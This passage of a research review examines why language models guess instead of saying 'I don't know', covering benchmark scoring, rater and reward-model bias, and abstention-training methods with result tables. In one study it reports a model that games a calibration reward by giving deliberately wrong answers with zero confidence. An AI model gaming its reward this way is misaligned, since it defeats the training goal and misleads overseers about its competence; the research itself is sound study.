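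They reply that people handle the same difference easily. A student guesses on an exam but not when a friend asks for directions. Under current tests, they argue, models are always in "exam mode", and stating the rule would at least signal when a model is taking an exam. That only helps if the model learns to be more careful when there is no rule, which an open-rubric test can't check. They also mention leaving the rule unstated but setting the penalty to suit each question, so that a made-up elevator limit is penalized more than a made-up acronym. This would test whether a model can judge the stakes without being told, though somebody would still have to decide how harmful each error is.

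Companies that build products with a model could also state the penalty on their users' behalf. A hospital could put a threshold in the instructions its system adds to every conversation, so a nurse checking a dose wouldn't have to mention it. This would work for specialized products but not for a general chatbot, where one question might be about a film and the next about a drug.

### Whether users would accept more abstention

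Developers may also have a commercial reason to build models that guess, regardless of how benchmarks score them. A chatbot that often says "I don't know" could lose customers to one that always answers, even if many of the answers are wrong. If so, fixing the benchmarks would achieve less than Kalai and colleagues hope.

The consistency check gives some idea of how much abstention users might face. With it, Gemini 3 Pro would leave about 30% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, and the other three models between 44% and 49%. Few people would put up with that in a search tool. But SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, and a model's answers should agree much more often on everyday questions. The check also requires three calls to the model instead of one, which would be a real expense for a free product. Kalai and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and note that other methods are more effective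 or cheaper.

The objection is also weaker if users can get a guess that is labeled as one. "I'm not sure, but it may be Michio Sugeno" gives the reader something to check. Most of the ten benchmarks would give this reply no more credit than the same answer stated confidently, and some might reject it for not matching the required format.

The *Nature* paper doesn't study how users actually react. If people do prefer confident guesses, that preference could also enter training directly through the raters whose choices developers use in preference tuning.

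### Different habits under the same benchmarks

Benchmarks can't fully explain how much a model guesses, because the leading companies all compete on roughly the same public tests, yet their models abstain at very different rates. On the memory questions in FACTS, GPT-5 mini abstained on 68% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2%. In the *Nature* experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions without being told to.

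Kalai and colleagues' argument doesn't require every company to follow the incentive to train models to guess. A company can resist it if it values reliability enough, though Claude gave up 9 points of accuracy this way. Still, the argument is hard to test if some companies follow the incentive and others ignore it, because it can then explain both models that guess and models that abstain. It would be easier to assess if it predicted how much more a given model would abstain after the scoring changed.

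### Tests that already penalize errors

Some evaluations have changed their scoring to penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and tells models to abstain when unsure, which comes close to an open rubric. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" with the same penalty. Kalai and colleagues consider this scoring better than plain accuracy, though the 50% confidence threshold it implies won't suit every use.

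*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) studies scoring rules for multiple-choice tests, including one that takes off 1/(N − 1) points for an error on a question with N options. With four options, the penalty is a third of a point, and a blind guess earns nothing on average:

1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0

This removes the reward for random guessing but does little to encourage caution. A model that can rule out one of the four options has a one-in-three chance of being right, so guessing still raises its expected score even though it will usually be wrong.

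*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites the argument about incentives as a reason for a new benchmark that rewards restraint. The benchmark includes questions about invented things and about events after a model's training ended. However, Kalai and colleagues expect separate tests like this one to have little effect while the main benchmarks stay the same.

AA-Omniscience has been public since November 2025, so we can look for signs that its penalty for wrong answers changed how models behave. The hallucination rates of Google's models fell sharply with Gemini 3.1 Pro and again with Gemini 4 Argon, as we would expect if the penalty had an effect. But the rates of OpenAI's models rose for months while the leaderboard was running and only came back down with GPT-6 Astra. Google may have responded to the new score or reduced errors for other reasons.

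## Whether preference tuning discourages "I don't know"

Companies can also teach a model to guess through preference tuning, whatever the public benchmarks reward. Critics describe this as a chain of four steps:

1. Raters choose confident answers over uncertain ones.
2. Reward models trained on those choices give uncertain answers lower scores.
3. Training a language model against such a reward model makes it abstain less.
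4. The model therefore makes more errors.

Decent evidence supports the claims about raters and reward models, though it comes from older systems. The evidence that preference tuning reduces abstention and increases errors is much weaker, and some evidence supports the opposite conclusion.

### How raters treat uncertain language

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain", in the four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Each example in these datasets pairs a response that raters chose with one they rejected.

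Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected responses and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When one response in a pair was plain and the other had a weakener, raters chose the one with the weakener 9% less often. The raters preferred plain statements to expressions of doubt, and they didn't favor extra certainty either.

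The bias is small, and some of it may be reasonable. People and models are wrong more often when they are unsure, so a rater who checked the facts carefully would also reject more of the uncertain responses. To measure a dislike of uncertainty alone, researchers would have to show raters the same answer with and without a hedge. Zhou and colleagues also counted hedges in general, not abstentions. A rater who dislikes "I think it's Nouakchott" might still prefer "I don't know" to a wrong capital.

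People use hedges well when mistakes carry a penalty. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game about obscure capital cities, with help from an AI called Marvin that was wrong half the time. Players gained 1 point for relying on a correct answer, lost 1 point for relying on a wrong one (an error penalty of 1), and got 0 for choosing to look the answer up. When Marvin hedged its wrong answers and sounded sure of its right ones, the players made the right decision 97% of the time.

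In a separate test, 25 other people saw only the opening words of Marvin's answers. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements marked as certain, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. An unhedged error is therefore about as misleading as one marked as certain. A rater comparing two chatbot responses has no such stake in the answer, so preference data may understate how much users value a warning.

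### What reward models learn from those choices

Zhou and colleagues then had the reward model score openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing uncertainty −1.86.

Under the standard formula for reward models, the 5.9-point gap between plain and uncertain openings predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Real raters preferred it only slightly, so the reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated their preference. The comparison is rough, because the openings contained no answer and the reward model had probably seen few replies like that in training.

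Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a cleaner test by keeping the answer the same. They took responses from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and added a prompt explaining that each response would come with a confidence score from 0 to 10. One copy of a response got a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other a random one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when raters had rejected the response. When they gave the rejected response high confidence and the chosen one low confidence, the models rated the rejected response higher much more often than before.

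A good reward model would favor high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain stated confidence scores, so reward models get little training in comparing confidence with quality. The bias could come as much from this gap in the data as from raters' preferences.

### Whether training passes the bias on

Leng and colleagues also trained models on these rewards using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for preference tuning. They started from an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. One run used an ordinary reward model, and another used a corrected one, retrained to favor high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The table shows the models' calibration errors, in percentage points,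 when they answered without reasoning first.

| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 9.3 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 49.5 | 38.5 |

After training with the ordinary reward model, the stated confidence also became almost useless for choosing when to abstain. On all six tests, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was between 50% and 52%, about the same as a coin flip, compared with 52% to 61% before the training. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can make a language model overconfident.

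The effect is less clear in ordinary preference tuning, where the prompts don't ask for confidence scores. In Leng and colleagues' results, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons for Llama 3 8B. For Mistral 7B it rose in most comparisons, usually by less than 2 points. They describe the overall result as worse calibration, despite the improvement in Llama.

A model's calibration error can also fall because it answers more questions correctly, even if it hasn't become more cautious. On grade-school math with step-by-step reasoning, Llama's calibration error fell from 44 points to 26 because its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Both calibration errors are close to the share of answers that were wrong (45% and 26%), which is what we would see if the model claimed nearly complete confidence every time.

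### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They cover part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. They compare the probability GPT-4 gave to an answer with how often answers given that probability were correct. The two matched closely for the pretrained model and much less closely after post-training.

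The plots don't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the rest of post-training. They are also weak evidence about abstention on open questions. In a multiple-choice question the model only has to recognize the right answer, while in an open question it can invent an answer. And poor calibration doesn't make it harder to choose which questions to skip if ranking the answers by confidence still gives the same order.

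A finished model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers can still be useful. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right. At a similar level of confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. The paper describes measuring calibration in long answers as an open area of research.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on open-ended questions. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped the replies that meant the same thing, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies were Paris, however phrased, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, using two sets of math problems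 and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

Base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Post-trained models were often overconfident. The most useful comparison for isolating the effect of preference tuning follows Mistral 7B through three stages. The base and instruction-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated. The version that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, was much worse calibrated.

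Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. Pretraining and instruction tuning penalize a model for giving the wrong probability to a text, so a model that is right 60% of the time when it is 70% confident could lower its penalty by reducing its confidence. Preference tuning does not correct overconfidence in this way.

A simple example shows how overconfidence could arise even if raters had no bias against doubt. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and these are also the chances that each answer is right. Its replies are right on average

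0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. If it always gave the likelier answer, it would be right 60% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the model to repeat the likelier one, until its replies agree 100% of the time but are still right only 60% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues' consistency check wouldn't catch such a model's errors. But it caught many errors in the four leading models they tested, so those models' answers still disagreed often enough after post-training for the check to be useful.

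### Abstention and errors after preference tuning

Overconfidence and unwillingness to abstain are different problems, and few studies measure abstention before and after preference tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues did so using the versions of Tülu 3 that its developers released after each stage of post-training, testing how often each version abstained on questions with no definite answer.

Abstention tended to rise on most kinds of question during both instruction tuning and DPO, contrary to what critics of preference tuning would predict. The main exception was questions whose context left out a key detail, such as the weight of a dog that needs medicine. Abstention on these questions dropped sharply during instruction tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. Results were similar for the larger 70-billion-parameter version.

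Zhou and colleagues found a change in the other direction for hedging. OpenAI's base and instruction-tuned GPT-3 models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained with human feedback used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models. Both findings could be true, since a model might decline more questions that have no answer and also sound surer of the answers it gives. Neither study covers questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, which matter most for SimpleQA and FACTS.

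OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but made large gains after training with human feedback. In Leng and colleagues' direct-answer tests, ordinary PPO raised Llama's accuracy from 72% to 76% on CommonsenseQA and from 87% to 91% on SciQ. These results show that a model can become more accurate and less calibrated in the same training run. However, the tests don't reward abstention, so they don't measure how preference tuning affects guessing on obscure facts.

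OpenAI also warned that training with human feedback could make a model too cautious on harmless requests, including by "excessively hedging". Whether preference tuning makes a model hedge more or less seems to depend on what raters and developers reward.

### Imitating answers that the model doesn't know

Instruction tuning can increase errors before preference tuning begins. When a person writes an example answer that contains a fact the model never learned, training on that answer teaches the model to state something it has no basis for.

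Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, an older Google model. They gave the base model 170 attempts at each question, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and labeled a fact "unknown" if the model never produced the right answer. They then trained copies of the model on equal-sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts.

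The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it did so. Accuracy, in percent, roughly followed

36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model had learned, each as a share of the training set. Learning an unknown fact therefore did about as much harm as learning a known one did good. The pattern also appeared on types of question that weren't in the training set. Teaching the model where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming the founders of organizations.

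Some of the damage was to facts the model had already learned. After short training on unknown facts alone, it still got 96% of the questions it had answered most reliably before right, but after 50 passes through the same data, that fell to 56%. Since the model could already answer these questions correctly, the new errors didn't come from answering more questions.

In another run, half of the training examples were unknown, and the researchers replaced those examples' answers with "I don't know". The table shows the effect on results across all test questions, calculated from the published attempt rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

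| Training | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, original answers | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Short, "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| Long, original answers | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Long, "I don't know" for unknown facts | 34% | 21% | 44% |

The new labels prevented about five errors for each correct answer lost with short training, and about nine with long training. Accuracy on attempted questions was 62% in both cases, so longer training no longer reduced it.

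Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. During training, a model can't work out the right answer to an unfamiliar question, so it learns the kind of answer such questions usually have. It then gives that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

They showed this with Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. On new questions, the model's guesses moved toward B and C as the questions became less familiar. In a trivia experiment, labeling the unfamiliar examples "I don't know" taught the model to abstain on unfamiliar questions. Giving the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen examples made it abstain about equally often on familiar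 and unfamiliar questions.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which a model's newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their findings may also apply to DPO, since preferred answers can contain facts the model lacks, but they didn't test this.

### Rewards from a checker instead of a rater

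Kang and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning can encourage either guessing or abstaining, depending on the reward. They trained Llama 2 with PPO under two scoring rules, both of which gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also lost 3 points, but learned to say "I don't know" when abstaining scored 0.

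For long answers, they used reward models that score claims for factual accuracy. A reward model can also make mistakes about unfamiliar subjects, and if it gives high scores to false claims, it trains the language model to make more of them. They therefore designed reward models that avoid overrating unfamiliar claims. On biographies and plot summaries, training with these cautious reward models produced factual answers more reliably than training with ordinary reward models or instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning from a learned reward model can therefore reduce errors, as long as the reward depends on factual accuracy.

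Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a clearer link to guessing than preference tuning does. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition math problems. They used the usual reward, which scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

All four models abstained less afterward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions, for instance by deleting a key number, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table shows the same Qwen model after each kind of training.

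| Result | Ordinary problems only | 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Correct on grade-school math (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% |
| Correct on a 2023 math competition | 57% | 50% |

The model improved on factual questions even though it had practiced abstaining only on math. But all the answerable test questions were math, so we can't tell whether the model learned to recognize unanswerable factual questions or just to say "I don't know" to most questions outside math. The new reward also gave no credit for abstaining on a solvable problem that the model couldn't solve, so it didn't directly teach the model to admit gaps in its own knowledge.

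The Tülu 3 results fit this pattern. Abstention rose on most kinds of question during instruction tuning and DPO, then fell during the final stage, which used no human preferences. That stage was reinforcement learning on math and on instructions that a program can check.

### Reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained to reason at length. They compared a version of DeepSeek R1 built on Llama 70B and s1.1 built on Qwen 32B with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in math and science, where reasoning models are strongest. When s1.1 was allowed more reasoning, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same on one test and fell on another.

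The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't use it to abstain. If so, their failure to abstain comes less from lacking the information they need to do it well than from not using it.

These findings don't necessarily hold for all current models. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made far fewer errors with reasoning than without. That test covers facts a model may or may not know, so a model could improve on it and still get worse at declining questions that have no definite answer.

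*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that some of the difficulty remains. It gave models descriptions of someone's preferences that were too incomplete to settle a question. The models filled the gaps with assumptions instead of abstaining, for example by completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. Offering "uncertain" as an option solved the problem in some settings but not in others, so the models sometimes failed to recognize that information was missing.

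*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on grade-school math with a penalty for wrong answers and a score of 0 for "I don't know". The model kept answering until the penalty passed a critical level, which the published thresholds put at a little over 2. At that penalty, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above roughly 70%. At the start of the low-penalty runs, the model was right on 71% to 73% of the problems it answered.

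This match suggests that the training responded mainly to how often the model was right overall. Below the critical penalty, the model still answered most of the problems where its chance of success was too low to justify answering. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained even on problems that it had always solved before training. A reward can therefore make a model more or less willing to answer without teaching it to judge each question well. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

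### A default of declining to answer

Post-training can also build abstention into a model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced parts of the internal computation of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a "can't answer" pathway that is active by default when someone asks a question. When the question contains a familiar name, internal recognition signals switch the pathway off, and the model answers.

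This mechanism would explain some hallucinations. If a model recognizes a person's name but lacks the fact the user wants, recognition alone may be enough to switch off the default, and the model then guesses. Users would see few invented answers about unknown people and more about slightly famous people.

Training a model only to continue text is unlikely to make it decline questions by default, so post-training probably created or strengthened the pathway. The finding doesn't show whether preference tuning or some other stage was responsible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training always removes "I don't know".

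### What companies disclose about their models

Companies publish more about how they want models to behave than about how they reward them. OpenAI's guidance makes clear that the company prefers no answer to a wrong one, but it doesn't specify what score "I don't know" gets during training.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 user prompts. OpenAI told the raters to judge whether a response was what the user would have wanted. A user who wants an answer might well prefer a plausible guess to "I don't know". However, this was an evaluation, and OpenAI may have instructed its training raters differently. OpenAI also acknowledges in the report that vague instructions to raters can lead to unwanted behavior.

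OpenAI based GPT-4's reward partly on raters' preferences and partly on written rules. GPT-4 itself classified some responses against the rules, for example to separate a well-phrased refusal from a rambling one, and OpenAI added the result to the reward. OpenAI used this system for safety, but a developer could reward or penalize "I don't know" the same way, whatever the raters preferred.

Later descriptions can be quite general. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* credits new alignment techniques, using data derived from smaller models, with improving the model's "understanding of nuance, and natural conversation". That could involve more hedging, less hedging or neither. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the instruction-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining, apparently because of the risk of teaching it unfamiliar facts.

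Preference tuning can't by itself explain the differences between model families in FACTS, because it is standard practice at the leading companies. Cheng and colleagues don't identify a cause. The companies might instruct their raters differently, give different rewards for abstaining or use different amounts of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

Research on image questions is also inconclusive. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared several open image models before and after fine-tuning and found no consistent change in calibration. On one test, LLaVA-7B's calibration error rose from 7.5 to 10.5 points, while Qwen-VL's stayed at about 7. The fine-tuning wasn't specifically preference tuning, and a model's calibration doesn't determine how much detail it puts in an answer.

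Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer errors on AA-Omniscience than Gemini 3 Pro, with almost the same accuracy. This looks like the result of different post-training, but that is a guess, since Google could have changed other things too. A company could test the guess by publishing abstention and error rates for the same model after each stage of training. Outside researchers were able to measure these rates for Tülu 3.

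## Training and prompting models to abstain

Outside researchers can retrain open models, but not commercial ones, to find out what makes a model guess. If two training runs start from the same model, use the same questions and differ only in the reward, a large difference in how often the two models abstain must come from the reward. Researchers can also measure how many correct answers are lost for each error avoided, and whether training improved the model's risk–coverage curve or only moved the model along it.

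### Labeling what a model doesn't know

One approach is to find out which questions a model gets wrong and train it to express doubt about them. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this in four steps:

1. The model answers every question in a training set once.
2. The researchers compare its answers with the reference answers and separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
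3. They write a training example for each question. It gives the reference answer, asks whether the model is sure, and ends with "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
4. They fine-tune the model on all the examples.

A system can then treat "I am unsure" as an abstention.

In a variant, the researchers sort the questions by how much the model's answers vary. They ask each question ten times and calculate the entropy of the answers,

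u = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the ten replies that gave a particular answer. If all ten agree, u is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, u is 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the "unsure" ending.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues scored models by average precision. They ranked each model's answers by confidence, then averaged the accuracy of the attempted answers over the possible confidence cutoffs. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest gain was on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, where LLaMA-13B rose from 52% to 69%. Both losses were on subjects the training questions hadn't covered.

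Other datasets replace the reference answer with "I don't know". Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built one as a baseline for their method. They sampled 256 answers to each question and used the "I don't know" label only if all 256 were wrong. If a model answers a question correctly just 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of getting at least one of 256 tries right, so the question would usually keep its original label. The "I don't know" labels therefore mark only questions that the model almost never answers correctly. They also go out of date, because which questions the model can answer changes as training continues.

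The table shows how this affected Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model had no documents to consult. The last column is what remains after subtracting the correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Reference answers only | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for gaps | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
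| The model's own reasoning, with "I don't know" for gaps | 40.4% | 48.1% | 11.5% |

The version trained with "I don't know" labels gave 14.3 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than the untrained model and only 5 fewer errors. Skipping questions at random would have done better, avoiding about 1.1 errors per correct answer lost. Most of the lost correct answers were due to fine-tuning on reference answers, which alone cut accuracy to 28.9%, a drop consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' work on unfamiliar facts. Compared with the model fine-tuned only on reference answers, the version with labels made 31.6 fewer errors and gave 3.1 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, avoiding about ten errors per correct answer lost.

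The version in the last row was trained on reasoning that the model itself had generated, so it kept its accuracy, but it abstained slightly less than before.

Over-abstention was worst on grade-school math. Before this training, the model got 83% of the problems right. After training with "I don't know" labels, it abstained on 91% and got 2% right. Some of the drop was lost ability, since fine-tuning on reference answers alone lowered accuracy to 16%. Training on the model's own reasoning kept accuracy at 80%.

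When Llama had retrieved documents to read, the version trained with "I don't know" labels abstained on 18% of the CRAG questions but on only 3% of those in another dataset, Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries. It answered 48% of the Natural Questions wrong, compared with 51% before training.

### A reward that separates abstentions from errors

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with three possible rewards:

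- +1 for a correct answer
- 0 for an abstention
- −1 for a wrong answer

This is the scoring rule with L = 1, so answering pays when the chance of being right is above 50%. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the algorithm reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. With c correct and w wrong answers in a group of n, that average is

(c − w) / n

An abstention scores 0, which is above the average score whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Training doesn't require labels for gaps in the model's knowledge, because each new batch of answers reveals them.

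Wei, Yang and colleagues compared this with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They trained on CRAG and tested on it and three other sets of factual questions. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's averages over all four sets.

| Documents | Training | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Abstention scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
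| No | Abstention scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Abstention scores −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Abstention scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Changing that one number greatly shifted the balance between errors and correct answers. Without documents, the change avoided 7.5 errors for each correct answer lost, so it was worthwhile if the penalty for an error was above about 0.13 of the credit for a correct answer. With documents, it avoided 3.7, which raised that threshold to 0.27. The model trained with the neutral score and given documents also got more questions right than the untrained model and made about a third as many errors, so it would score higher at any penalty.

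The gains were smaller for a larger model. Llama 3.3 70B's average error rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%.

Most of the improvement carried over to new questions. On MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, training cut Llama's wrong answers without documents from 64.7% to 16.0%. But it got only 8.2% right, so with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. On grade-school math it abstained on just 3% of the problems and got 85% right, so it avoided the collapse that the "I don't know" labels had caused.

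Two further runs varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of a, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. These are the results on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

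Raising the setting from −0.5 to 0 avoided almost seven errors for each correct answer lost, while raising it from 0 to +0.5 avoided only 0.6. Wei, Yang and colleagues consider +0.5 too cautious, and they are right if the error penalty is 1. With a penalty of 3, which matches the 75% threshold of the +0.5 setting, +0.5 scores 3.1 and 0 scores −1.6.

The grader matters as much as the reward. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got essentially none right. The check probably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, so the model lost a point for them and learned to abstain.

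They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. With documents, it lowered Llama's average error rate from 54% to 51%. Refreshing the pairs with the model's new answers cut the rate to 32% by the third round, but a fourth round raised it to 43%.

### A reward for accurate confidence

A model trained on a single reward for abstaining learns one threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to give an answer every time along with a number for its confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

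c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1. A wrong answer with full confidence loses 1, and a wrong answer with no confidence scores 0.

To see why honesty pays, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is then

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

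The last term is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, and 0.20 if it reports 100%. A model that reports q = p scores p² on average, which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Not every reward for calibration has the second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 20% chance of being right averages −0.30 if it reports its confidence honestly, but it can score 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. In a guessing game with five options, Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with this penalty gave invalid answers with zero confidence almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but useless. This didn't happen on ordinary questions, where the model was only slightly less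 accurate than one trained with the squared penalty.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. It then tested the model on HotpotQA with both paragraphs present and on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
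|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Because the model never abstains, its error rate is 100% minus its accuracy. RLCR didn't reduce that rate on HotpotQA (37.9%, compared with 37.0% for the ordinary reward), but it made the model's confidence useful for deciding which questions to skip. After ordinary training, a right answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence, so applying a confidence cutoff would have been no better than skipping questions at random. After RLCR, the right answer had the higher confidence 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% on the other datasets, which improves the risk–coverage curve.

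The confidence scores are less reliable on new questions. When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (Annick Bricaud), the model trained only for correctness named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also invented a winner, but with 25% confidence, which most cutoffs would reject. Across SimpleQA, though, the RLCR model was overconfident, getting only 12% right with a calibration error of 34 points. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right with a calibration error of 30 points, so its confidence must often have been far too low, and a strict cutoff would have withheld many correct answers.

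Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error. When they told it to answer every HotpotQA question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 31 percentage points. They argue that such a reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. They add that a model that abstains on hard questions early in training may stop trying them and never learn to answer them.

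### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can let a model answer every question and filter the results instead of training it to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches across three models and three sets of factual questions. Their filter was a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether the model's answer is correct. They compared it at equal attempt rates with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a variant of TruthRL that adjusts the value of abstaining as training proceeds.

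| Abstention method | Share of answers wrong with that method | Original model plus probe | Model trained only for accuracy, plus probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Models trained with R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the original models would have with a filter. TruthRL improved on the original model's curve by about 4.5 points, mostly because the model had learned to answer better. It chose which questions to skip about as well as a filter that measured how well ten sampled answers agreed in meaning. The original model would have given wrong answers to 84.3% of the questions TruthRL skipped and 84.6% of those the filter skipped.

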